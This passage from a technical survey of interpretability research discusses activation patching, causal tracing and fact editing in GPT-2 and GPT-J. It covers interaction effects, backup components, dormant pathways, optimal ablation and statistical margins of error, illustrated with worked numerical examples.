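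| C needs either | Restoring (gain) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C needs either | Breaking (loss) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The sign of the interaction depends on the direction of the patch, so an interaction of +1 could mean that A and B are both required or that either one is enough. Using a different score doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because a patch that leaves the output unchanged has zero effect on any scale.

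Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination and promotes "Prize". Breaking the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word prevents the correct answer. In a corrupted run on random words, restoring the neuron is enough to bring the answer back, because its saved activation already reflects both words. Restoring the head alone is not enough, since "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who only restored components would find the neuron but miss the head and embeddings that supply its input.

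Backup components resemble the either-or circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which studies how models compensate for lost components during factual recall, estimates that backups make up about 70 percent of a lost contribution. The compensation also occurs in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious explanation, because it trains a network not to rely on any single part.

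In a constructed example, a head adds 1.0 to the answer's log-odds, and its backup adds 0.7 only if the head fails. Breaking the head lowers the log-odds by 0.3, breaking the backup has no effect, and breaking both lowers the log-odds by 1.0. A single patch can't measure the head's full contribution, even in log-odds, because the backup compensates inside the network. Measuring probability understates the contribution further when the model is confident. If the answer's probability starts at 0.95, breaking the head lowers it by 1.6 percentage points and breaking both lowers it by 7.5, so the head seems to provide about a fifth of the joint effect, compared with three tenths in log-odds.

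*The Hydra Effect* also describes late MLP layers that lower the probability of the most likely token. If these layers do this less when breaking an earlier component makes the answer less likely, they would also make that component's contribution look smaller than it is.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares such cases to a philosophical puzzle in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw preempts his. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough to break it, the result is overdetermined. Either way, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, so a test that removes only her throw suggests it made no difference.

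Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption, which is easier to detect than overdetermination. Backups usually compensate only partly, so a researcher can find the main head, disable it and then test the other heads again. In overdetermination, no single component has a noticeable effect, so the researcher can't identify a first one to disable. In Mueller's example, one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and either is almost enough to make the model predict a country. He recommends both removing a component's activation where it is active and inserting it where it isn't.

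He also acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each is detectable. But a saturated score can make additive effects look overdetermined. Suppose an answer would have a probability of 0.50 without two components that each add 4 to its log-odds. Removing either one lowers the probability by only 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.50. In log-odds, removing either one loses 4 and removing both loses 8, so neither component is redundant.

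### The interaction inside a single patch

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that even a single patch can contain an interaction. One side of it is the patched component, and the other is everything that bypasses the component on its way to the output. The clean and corrupted runs treat both sides alike. In a restoring run only the component is clean, and in a breaking run only the component is corrupted. For any score,

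gain from restoring = restored − corrupted

loss from breaking = clean − broken = gain from restoring + interaction

interaction = clean − restored − broken + corrupted

The last line is the difference-scale formula from the clinical trials, with the component and its bypass as the two treatments. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the gain the pure indirect effect and the loss the natural indirect effect. (Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what they call the pure one, so papers can mean opposite directions by the same name.)

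The size of the disagreement between restoring and breaking a component depends on the score. In the hypothetical example from the discussion of total and indirect effects, "Paris" had a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run, 0.30 after restoring one MLP layer and 0.60 after breaking it. In probability, the gain from restoring is 0.25, the loss from breaking is 0.20 and the interaction is −0.05, so the loss is 80 percent of the gain. In log-odds, the gain is 2.10, the loss is 0.98 and the interaction is −1.12, so the loss is less than half of the gain.

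The interaction arises because the residual stream carries information past every component, and later layers process the sum nonlinearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that its size is at most the product of three quantities: how far the corrupted prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the score curves as a function of the residual stream. If the score is linear in the stream over the relevant range, the interaction is zero. For a component in the last layer, the logit difference is close to linear, apart from the final rescaling, but probability is still nonlinear because of the softmax.

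Their most detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 Small completing prompts like the one about John and Mary. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted ones, and measured the logit difference. The ranks below are among all 144 heads:

| Heads | Rank by gain from restoring | Rank by loss from breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9, which copies the right name | 1 | 12 |
| Four backup heads that behave like copying heads | 4 to 12 | 15 to 128 |
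| Nine early heads that help to detect the repeated name | 19 to 139 | 2 to 26 |

Restoring head 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but breaking it lowers the difference by only 0.294. The interaction of −2.281 cancels most of the gain from restoring it. The nine early heads show the opposite pattern. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, and restoring one of these heads has little effect because the heads that would use its output still have corrupted inputs. Those heads are working in the clean run, so breaking an early head there has a larger effect.

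These results are measured in logit difference, so the softmax can't have caused them. A score that is linear in the logits removes the interactions that come from the softmax, but not those from the network's own nonlinear layers.

The two directions agree more closely when the original and corrupted prompts are similar. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the name prompts by swapping the names already in them, the rank correlation between gains and losses was 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. With new names, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. On a grammar task in which only one word changes between singular and plural, it was 0.996. Their bound explains this, because switching between similar prompts changes both the component and its bypass only a little. None of the five tasks tests recall of a fact about a subject. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum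 changes the entire subject, so high agreement on grammar prompts doesn't guarantee high agreement on factual recall.

### Why single scores don't predict a group's effect

The loss from breaking two components together is the sum of their separate losses plus one interaction term. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that a larger group needs such a term for every pair, triple and larger subset. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million of these terms, and patching heads one at a time measures none of them.

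Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 heads for the name-completion task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues broke these heads, the remaining ones, and all of them together:

| Heads they broke | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The first two losses add up to 6.19, but breaking all the heads together causes a loss about 2.5 smaller than that, and smaller than the loss from breaking the circuit alone. This was true on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few extreme prompts don't explain it. The 118 other heads help while the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name once it is broken.

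A single head's contribution can change sign in the same way. Head 10.7, one of the two harmful heads, lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 after the researchers break the copying heads. A score for this head is therefore incomplete without a description of the state of the rest of the model.

Testing pairs and groups directly also identifies some of the backups. The loss from breaking head 10.2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the copying heads are disabled. But three of the four backup heads in the earlier table have almost the same effect whether or not the copying heads work, even though their interactions with the model as a whole are negative. A negative interaction alone therefore doesn't show that a head is a backup.

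### Searching for the strongest group

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for the group of components with the largest joint effect, instead of ranking components separately. They give each component a mask value m and compute its output as

output = (1 − m) × normal output + m × output saved from another run

A mask of 0 leaves a component's output alone, and a mask of 1 completely replaces it with the output from another run. For fact recall, that run has heavy noise on the embeddings, so this is a breaking experiment. The goal is to find the group with the highest average score, using no more than a chosen number of components. Testing every group is infeasible, since GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads alone form about 770 trillion groups of ten.

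Two simpler methods serve as comparisons:

- **Top-k selection** scores every component alone and takes the highest-ranked ones. It ignores all interactions between them.
- **Greedy selection** starts with the best component and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the group so far. It takes interactions with the chosen components into account, but selecting 40 percent of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads requires about 460,000 evaluations on the whole dataset.

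Yan and colleagues avoid these evaluations by allowing masks between 0 and 1, which makes it possible to improve all masks at once with gradients. They start every mask at 0.5 and minimise

1 / (1 + average score) + λ₁ × sum of m + λ₂ × sum of m × (1 − m)

The fraction shrinks as the score rises, and it prevents very large scores from producing unmanageable gradients. The λ₁ term favours small groups. The λ₂ term is largest when masks are at 0.5 and zero when they are at 0 or 1, so it discourages half-replaced components, which wouldn't correspond to a real patch. Yan and colleagues increase both weights during the search and stop when few enough masks exceed 0.5.

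### Which score the search maximises

For gender bias, they use Vig and colleagues' proportional change in the odds of two continuations, because odds of 1 mean the model treats the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations equally. If a continuation has several tokens, they take the ordinary average of the token probabilities, whereas Vig and colleagues took the geometric mean. The choice matters when one token is unlikely. For token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.45 and the geometric mean is 0.03.

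A factual prompt has one right continuation, and ideally the model would give it a probability of 1. For these prompts, Yan and colleagues define the score as the answer's probability before the intervention minus its probability after. They introduce this difference only as "another alternative" to the ratio and don't argue for either.

The published results for facts can't be probability differences, because they reach 21,155.90 and a probability difference can't exceed 1. They are probably ratios, though the paper gives no formula for a ratio with a single answer. These are the scores for MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small on 200 CounterFact facts:

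| Method | Up to 2.5% of neurons | Up to 5% | Up to 10% | Up to 15% | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random groups | 3.88 | 13.75 | 239.06 | 122.11 | 3.99 |
| Top-k selection | 27.49 | 66.02 | 107.60 | 197.02 | 32.35 |
| Gradient search | 755.95 | 1,790.33 | 8,376.24 | 21,155.90 | 0.13 |

The gradient search scores far higher in much less time. Top-k selection even scores lower than the best random group at 10 percent, which suggests that individual scores poorly predict the joint effect of many neurons.

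The size of the advantage is hard to interpret, because one fact can dominate an average of ratios. If the score is the probability before the change divided by the probability after it, minus one, the whole average of 21,156 could come from a single fact whose probability falls by a factor of about 4.2 million.

For attention heads, the methods differ much less. On Winobias, with 10 percent of the heads in GPT-2 Medium, top-k selection scores 0.374, the gradient search 0.381 and greedy selection 0.391. Greedy selection took almost 17 hours, and the gradient search took about five minutes. Yan and colleagues write that the gradient search beats top-k selection for every model and group size, but on WinoGender, a similar dataset, top-k selection scores 0.450 with 10 percent of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B and the gradient search scores 0.366.

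One reason for the search is that the effects of pairs of components aren't additive. On the profession prompts, the joint effect of two MLP layers in GPT-2 Small minus the sum of their separate effects ranges from about −37 to +11. The compounding of relative effects described earlier could explain some of the positive differences. Negative differences are better evidence that the layers interact, since two positive effects can't compound to less than their sum.

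A group's high score doesn't measure its share of the model's normal behaviour. On the profession prompts, Yan and colleagues' search finds a group of at most 15 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 Small with an effect of 8,655, while Vig and colleagues measured 112 when they changed all neurons together. The smaller group scores higher because, as Yan and colleagues report, about half of the components counteract the change, and the search leaves those out. The group helps show how strongly an intervention could shift the output, but it is less useful for explaining how the model usually produces that output.

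Yan and colleagues compare the components selected by different search methods, but not those selected using different scores. When a fifth of the heads in GPT-2 Small are selected, the overlap between the gradient and greedy searches is 0.64 (the number of heads selected by both divided by the number selected by either). The overlap between the gradient search and top-k selection is 0.44. For neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the gradient search tends to select from the first layer, while top-k selection takes more from later layers.

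It is therefore untested whether an absolute score would select different components for factual recall. On one prompt, the difference, ratio and logarithm would all rank the same group highest, but over many facts they may not. In a constructed example, 200 answers each start at a probability of 0.50. Breaking group 1 lowers all of them to 0.05, while breaking group 2 lowers ten of them to 0.0001 and leaves the rest unchanged.

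| Average over 200 facts | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.45 | 0.025 |
| Probability before / after, minus one | 9 | 250 |
| Fall in log-probability | 2.30 | 0.43 |

A search that maximises the ratio would select group 2, although 190 of the 200 facts don't depend on it. Maximising either of the other scores would select group 1.

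## Whether a high score predicts edits and holds up in repeated tests

All the scores compared so far measure how an intervention changes the model's output. If two of them rank components differently, researchers can't tell from the rankings alone which is right, so they need other evidence. Some comes from editing, because if a high-scoring layer stores a fact, changing that layer's weights should be a good way to change the fact. Researchers have also checked whether a successful patch uses a pathway that the model normally uses, tried gentler ways of removing information, and calculated how much an average could change with a new sample of facts.

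### Tracing scores and edits in GPT-J

Along with causal tracing, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME. It changes the second matrix of one MLP layer so that the layer produces a new output for the chosen subject. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on tracing effects averaged over many facts.

Individual facts often differ from that average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found many facts in GPT-J whose tracing effects are largest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit a fact, editing layer 6 should work less well for these. The researchers tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that the model completes correctly:

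1. They add Gaussian noise to the subject and restore the clean MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at one token.
2. For each layer, they keep the largest effect at any token and divide it by the gap between the clean and corrupted probabilities.
3. They use ROME to make the model give a chosen false answer, editing one of nine layers at a time.
4. They compare the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

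They measure success with a normalised score:

rewrite score = (P(false answer) after − P(false answer) before) / (1 − P(false answer) before)

For example, if an edit raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.90, the rewrite score is 0.88 / 0.98, or about 90 percent of the possible gain.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly less well where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. It was −0.006 with the unscaled scores that Meng and colleagues had used, so normalising didn't cause this result.

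Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict across all the layers:

| Information used for the prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing to the prediction, partly because ROME works at nearly every layer tested. Its average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer except the last, where the published prediction errors imply an average close to zero. Most of the 94.7 percent therefore comes from the difference between the one layer where editing fails and the eight where it almost always succeeds. No tracing score could predict much of the small variation that remains.

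The choice of layer explains less of the variance in other measures of success. One is the paraphrase score, which applies the rewrite formula to reworded prompts to check that the edit carries over to them. Layer choice explains 27.9 percent of its variance, and adding the tracing effect raises this to 30.3 percent. This gain is larger than for the rewrite score but still small, and it doesn't mean that higher tracing effects go with better edits. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite score, the paraphrase score and a score for leaving similar subjects unchanged, the average had a somewhat negative relation to the tracing effect at most layers.

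A fact spread over many layers might be easy to edit at any layer, which would hide a real relation between tracing effects and edit success. The researchers repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, but the tracing effect still added only 0.2 percentage points. They also replaced tracing with an experiment that sets MLP outputs to zero in a clean run and measures what share of the answer's probability disappears. That score didn't predict successful edits either, so the problem isn't limited to restoring under noise. Results were similar on GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset of facts.

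### Making the edit resemble the trace

The restoring step in tracing raises the probability of the right answer on a noisy prompt, while editing with ROME raises the probability of a false answer on a clean one. To test whether this difference hides a relation between tracing scores and editing success, Hase and colleagues designed four more editing tasks. They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the change over several layers), and ordinary fine-tuning restricted to one layer or five.

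| Task | Prompt | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing adds to the variance explained by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Clean | Raise a false answer | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Raise the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Lower the right answer | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Raise the right answer | 1.1 points |
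| Fact forcing | Noisy | Raise the right answer | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing is the editing task most similar to tracing, and with fine-tuning it shows the clearest positive relation between tracing effect and edit success. The tracing effect alone explains about 10 percent of the variance in edit success (a correlation of about 0.32). Most of this overlaps with differences between layers that hold for all facts, so the tracing effect adds only about three percentage points once the layer is known. Even in this task, always editing the same early-to-middle layer works better than choosing a layer for each fact from its trace.

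The noisy prompt seems to create the relation. Fact amplification has the same goal as fact forcing but uses a clean prompt, and there tracing scores add much less to the prediction. A tracing score may therefore be a better measure of how the model recovers from a noisy subject than of where to change a fact on an ordinary prompt. This fits Zhang and Nanda's concern that noise puts the model in a state it doesn't encounter on real text.

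### A failed score or a different question

These results could mean that tracing effects don't measure where a model stores a fact. They could also mean that tracing identifies the activations that carry the fact as the model answers, while editing depends on which weights can change that answer. Hase and colleagues prefer the second explanation.

In a constructed example, layers 15 to 20 together add 6 to the logit difference in favour of "Paris" over "Rome". An edit makes layer 6 add 10 in favour of "Rome" without changing what the later layers add, so the logit for "Rome" is now 4 higher than the logit for "Paris". Tracing would correctly identify layers 15 to 20 as the source of "Paris", even though the edit succeeded at layer 6.

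The correlations can't establish this explanation, because a score that measured nothing useful would also fail to predict edits. They do rule out the claim that a fact's trace shows which layer to edit for that fact. They also weaken a common way of validating scores, in which researchers edit a high-scoring component and treat success as confirmation. Edits also succeed in low-scoring layers, so the test needs to include those layers too.

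Tracing may still help with broader decisions, such as which token to edit. ROME works better on average when it targets the last subject token, where Meng and colleagues found the large MLP effects. Hase and colleagues note that comparing individual facts would give stronger evidence for this too. Their tests cover short English prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

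Yan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues as showing that tracing-guided editing can rival fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new information in the prompt. That result wouldn't by itself contradict Hase and colleagues, whose edits at layer 6 also worked very well. To show that the trace helps, researchers would have to apply the same editing method at layers with low tracing effects and get worse results.

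### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer an explanation for why edits can work in layers that don't hold the fact. They study patches that replace only part of a component's activation, along one direction v:

patched activation = original activation + (source projection − original projection) × v

The projections are the dot products of the two activations with v, which has length 1. This kind of patch is useful because a model may represent a feature as a direction spread over many neurons. However, it can change the answer by combining two directions that have nothing to do with how the model normally works. The first, called disconnected, differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, called dormant, could affect the output but has nearly the same value on both prompts.

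Their toy network shows how this happens. It has three neurons and simply returns its input x:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The signal passes through h₃. h₁ doesn't affect the output, and h₂ is zero for every input. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone doesn't change the output. But patching along the direction that combines them equally changes the neurons from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch reproduces the output of the run on 5 without changing h₃, because the difference in h₁ between the two runs activates h₂.

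This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions are therefore disconnected, meaning that moving the activations along them doesn't change the layer's output.

To see whether this happens in factual recall, Makelov and colleagues chose 40 pairs of facts from eight relations that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. They patched from one subject's last token to the other's, as from "The Colosseum is in" to "The Eiffel Tower is in". In each MLP layer they examined, they used gradients to search for the direction that most increased the logit of "Rome" over that of "Paris". They then compared three patches:

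| Patch | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| The direction they found | Often changes it to the other fact's answer |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | The effect disappears |
| All of the layer's neurons | Negligible |

As in the toy network, the effect of patching the direction depends on a part of it that can't reach the output. If the layer normally represented the fact with this direction, removing that part should make little difference, and patching every neuron should also transfer the fact.

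The layer may really represent the fact in two directions whose effects normally cancel, in which case patching all the neurons would also have no effect. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the same cancellation would have to occur in every MLP layer between two components that exchange the information. On the name-completion task, they also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, even though a random layer can't have learned to represent anything about the task.

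This illusion affects partial patches. When a researcher patches an entire MLP layer, the dormant direction takes its value from the source run, which is nearly the same as its value before the patch. The causal tracing results in earlier sections come from patching whole outputs or hidden states, so this mechanism doesn't call them into question.

It does help explain the editing results. ROME adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by how strongly the activation points in a chosen direction. An intervention along a single direction has almost the same form. Makelov and colleagues constructed such an intervention for each ROME edit, and it often closely matched the edit across a wide range of middle layers. When they removed the disconnected part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

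ROME can therefore change an answer by opening a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This supports the view that locating a fact and editing it are different questions, but it doesn't show that tracing locates facts correctly. Fine-tuning doesn't have to make the same kind of single-direction change, so dormant pathways explain less about the fine-tuning edits, which Hase and colleagues also couldn't predict from tracing.

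### Half the logit difference, but few changed answers

The size of such an effect depends heavily on whether researchers measure logits or changed answers. For the name-completion task, Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that tells the model whether the right name came first or second. They patched between "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with the first two names swapped. "Mary" is the right answer to both, so there is no gap between the runs to normalise by. They instead measure how much of the original preference the patch removes:

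fractional decrease = 1 − (logit difference after / logit difference before)

At 100 percent, the model gives both names equal probability, and above 100 percent it gives the wrong name a higher probability. They also report the share of prompts on which the patched model predicts the wrong name.

| Patch in GPT-2 Small | Average fractional decrease | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
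| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons in that MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the hidden state after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction that most shifts the copying heads' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removes 46.7 percent of the logit difference but rarely changes the answer. The average logit difference before the patch is about 3.5, which gives the right name odds of 33 to 1. The patch lowers it to about 1.9, which still gives the right name odds of more than 6 to 1.

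Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit score for judging a single component, because several components often contribute to the same signal. If three components each consistently remove half of the model's preference for an answer, none of them changes the answer alone, but all three together would. The share of flipped answers would therefore give each component a score of zero.

However, the average logit score can be high even when most answers stay the same. The last direction in the table has an average decrease above 100 percent but flips fewer than half of the answers. Large decreases on some prompts can make up for smaller ones on others. To show that a patch makes the model give a different fact, researchers therefore also need the share of flipped answers.

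Neither measure would have revealed the dormant pathway, because both depend only on the output. Makelov and colleagues found it by comparing the same score across several interventions. The direction in the hidden state passed this test, since removing the part that the copying heads can't read reduced its effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

### Removing a component with the least harmful constant

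Patches and ablations can also mislead by giving later layers an input they can't process properly. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation harms a model's performance: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which adds misleading information. Spoofing makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or gives later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model depends on the original information.

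They therefore ask how well the model could do without the component. They replace its activation with the same constant on every prompt, so that it carries no information about the prompt, and choose the constant that does the least damage:

best constant = the value that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's output and the normal output

There is no direct formula for this constant. Li and Janson start from the component's mean activation and improve it with gradient descent.

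No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. If a method picks its replacement at random from several values, its average loss is a weighted average of the losses from those values. That average can't be lower than the smallest of those losses, which the best constant matches or beats. This applies to zeros, means, and activations copied from a randomly chosen prompt, but not to a matched replacement such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, which depends on the original prompt.

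On the name-completion task, Li and Janson compared the damage from these methods for the attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Small. They also compared each method's ranking with the one from replacing the names with other names:

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the damage from this method (median) | Rank correlation with replacing the names |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
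| Mean activation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activation from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing can therefore be avoided without giving the model any information about the prompt. This is a good reason to be cautious about large effects from zeroing, including those in the neuron experiments described earlier. The higher correlation is encouraging, but a ranking that agrees with another patching method could still be wrong.

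For factual recall, Li and Janson apply the idea to causal tracing in GPT-2 XL. Instead of adding noise to the subject's embeddings, they replace them with a trained constant. They then restore attention or MLP outputs and calculate

recovery = 1 − average remaining loss / (average clean probability − average corrupted probability)

The remaining loss is how far the answer's probability stays below its clean value after the patch. It counts as zero if the patch raises the probability above that value, so the extra increase doesn't improve the component's score. The formula averages before dividing, so one fact with a tiny gap can't dominate the result.

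They trained the constants on 60 percent of the facts and tested both methods on the other 40 percent. The right answer's average probability was 30.6 percent in the clean run, 12.3 percent with added noise and 8.7 percent with the constant.

| Restored attention outputs at the last prompt token, five layers at a time | Recovery with noise | Recovery with the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 20.2% | 42.6% |
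| Average over windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The peak is about three times the average for these middle layers with noise, and 25 times the average with the constant. Unlike Meng and colleagues' tracing, the method also shows clear effects in single layers, with recoveries above 8 percent for attention layers 30, 32 and 34.

The difference in denominators doesn't explain the higher peak. With the constant, the gap is 21.9 percentage points instead of 18.3, and dividing by a larger gap would make the same gain look smaller.

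However, the training favours high peaks. Li and Janson choose the constant that minimises the remaining loss after restoring the component under test, whereas the noise isn't adjusted to help any component. Testing on new facts guards against a constant that suits only the training facts, but the constant is still chosen to help the component. The low values in the middle layers are more convincing, since those layers recover little even with constants trained to help them.

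A sharper peak also isn't necessarily more accurate. Li and Janson had no independent record of which layers recall each fact, and they didn't test whether the new scores predict edits. Their results do show that the apparent spread of a fact over many layers depends partly on how researchers remove the subject.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find the parts of a model responsible for a task, also trains constants, starting from the mean activation. It trains them to minimise the model's prediction loss on the task rather than the difference from the original model's output, so the two methods could give different constants for a component that normally harms performance.

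### How much an average could change with new facts

Even a well-designed experiment tests only a sample of facts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a patching result as an estimate of an average over a stated population of prompts and interventions. If every score lies between 0 and 1 and the researcher draws n independent examples at random, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds with probability of at least 1 − δ:

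margin = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05. With 1,000 facts the margin is 0.043, and a margin of 0.01 would need about 18,400 facts. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores within the limits, however uneven.

How well a sample estimates the average score depends on the score's limits, because a sample can miss rare, extreme cases. Suppose one fact in 10,000 has a probability ratio of a million and all the others have a ratio of 1. The population average is about 101, but a random sample of 1,000 facts has about a 90 percent chance of missing the rare fact and averaging exactly 1. If the score can't exceed 1, the rare fact can add at most 0.0001 to the population average.

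Asiaee's formulas assume scores from 0 to 1. For another bounded score, the margin grows in proportion to the width of its range. This gives the following margins for 1,000 facts:

| Score | Possible range | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised recovery, limited to 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | ±0.043 |
| Probability difference | −1 to 1 | ±0.086 |
| Log-probability change, treating any probability below one in a million as one in a million | −13.8 to 13.8 | ±1.19 nats |
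| Log-probability change without a minimum | Unlimited | No guaranteed margin |

Meng and colleagues' highest average effect, 8.7 percentage points over 1,000 facts, would have a range of about 0.1 to 17.3 points. Their figure for MLP layers, 6.6 points, would have a range that includes zero. These ranges are deliberately wide because they allow for scores anywhere from −1 to 1. Actual effects usually vary much less, so the wide ranges aren't evidence that the effects are due to chance.

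Setting a minimum probability limits the log-probability change but alters the score for very unlikely answers. Even then, the margin is 1.19 nats, which is wider than the 0.69-nat effect of doubling a probability. Reducing the margin to 0.1 nats would take about 141,000 facts. Like the log-probability change without a minimum, the logit difference has no limit, so it has no guaranteed margin.

Researchers can still calculate ordinary confidence intervals for log ratios from the variation in their sample. These are often much narrower, but they rely on the sample being large enough to represent rare extreme values. Researchers can also count the facts whose probability at least doubles. This still measures relative change, but each fact scores 0 or 1, so the margin for 1,000 facts is again 0.043. The count doesn't measure how far beyond doubling each probability goes.

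For activation patching, Asiaee bounds normalised recovery by replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. If a component recovers 40 percent of the gap on half of the prompts and loses 40 percent on the other half, its average recovery is zero before this clipping and 20 percent after it. With enough prompts, a researcher could therefore certify a positive effect for a component that does as much harm as good. Limiting the score to between −1 and 1 instead would keep the harmful cases but double the margin.

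The simple margin is also valid only if the researcher fixes the number of examples in advance. Someone who checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks good has more chances to be misled. Asiaee therefore gives confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid at every check. In the simplest version, the margin at 1,000 examples grows from 0.043 to 0.095. A more complex version, which adapts to the variation in the data, needed 10 to 30 times fewer examples in Asiaee's experiments.

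Testing many components creates a similar problem. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so if each range had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, about 60 ranges could be wrong. A standard correction divides that 5 percent by the number of heads, which raises the margin to 0.073 for scores from 0 to 1 and 1,000 facts. The correction matters most when a study reports only the highest-scoring head, because chance partly determines which head that is.

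Researchers may also want to concentrate on prompts or interventions where an explanation seems to fail, which would normally distort the average. Asiaee's method keeps drawing some interventions from the original distribution and gives less weight to interventions it selects more often than that distribution would, so the weighted average still estimates the original quantity.

Asiaee tested the methods on networks that recognise handwritten digits and on name completion in GPT-2 Small. Some explanations had reliably high scores, but some apparent differences between methods were too small for the data to support. The results also changed with the choice of interventions, so a narrow margin of error for CounterFact prompts corrupted with noise wouldn't apply to the same facts corrupted by replacing the subject. It also wouldn't rule out a dormant pathway, since a patch that works through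 one can have a large effect on every new sample.
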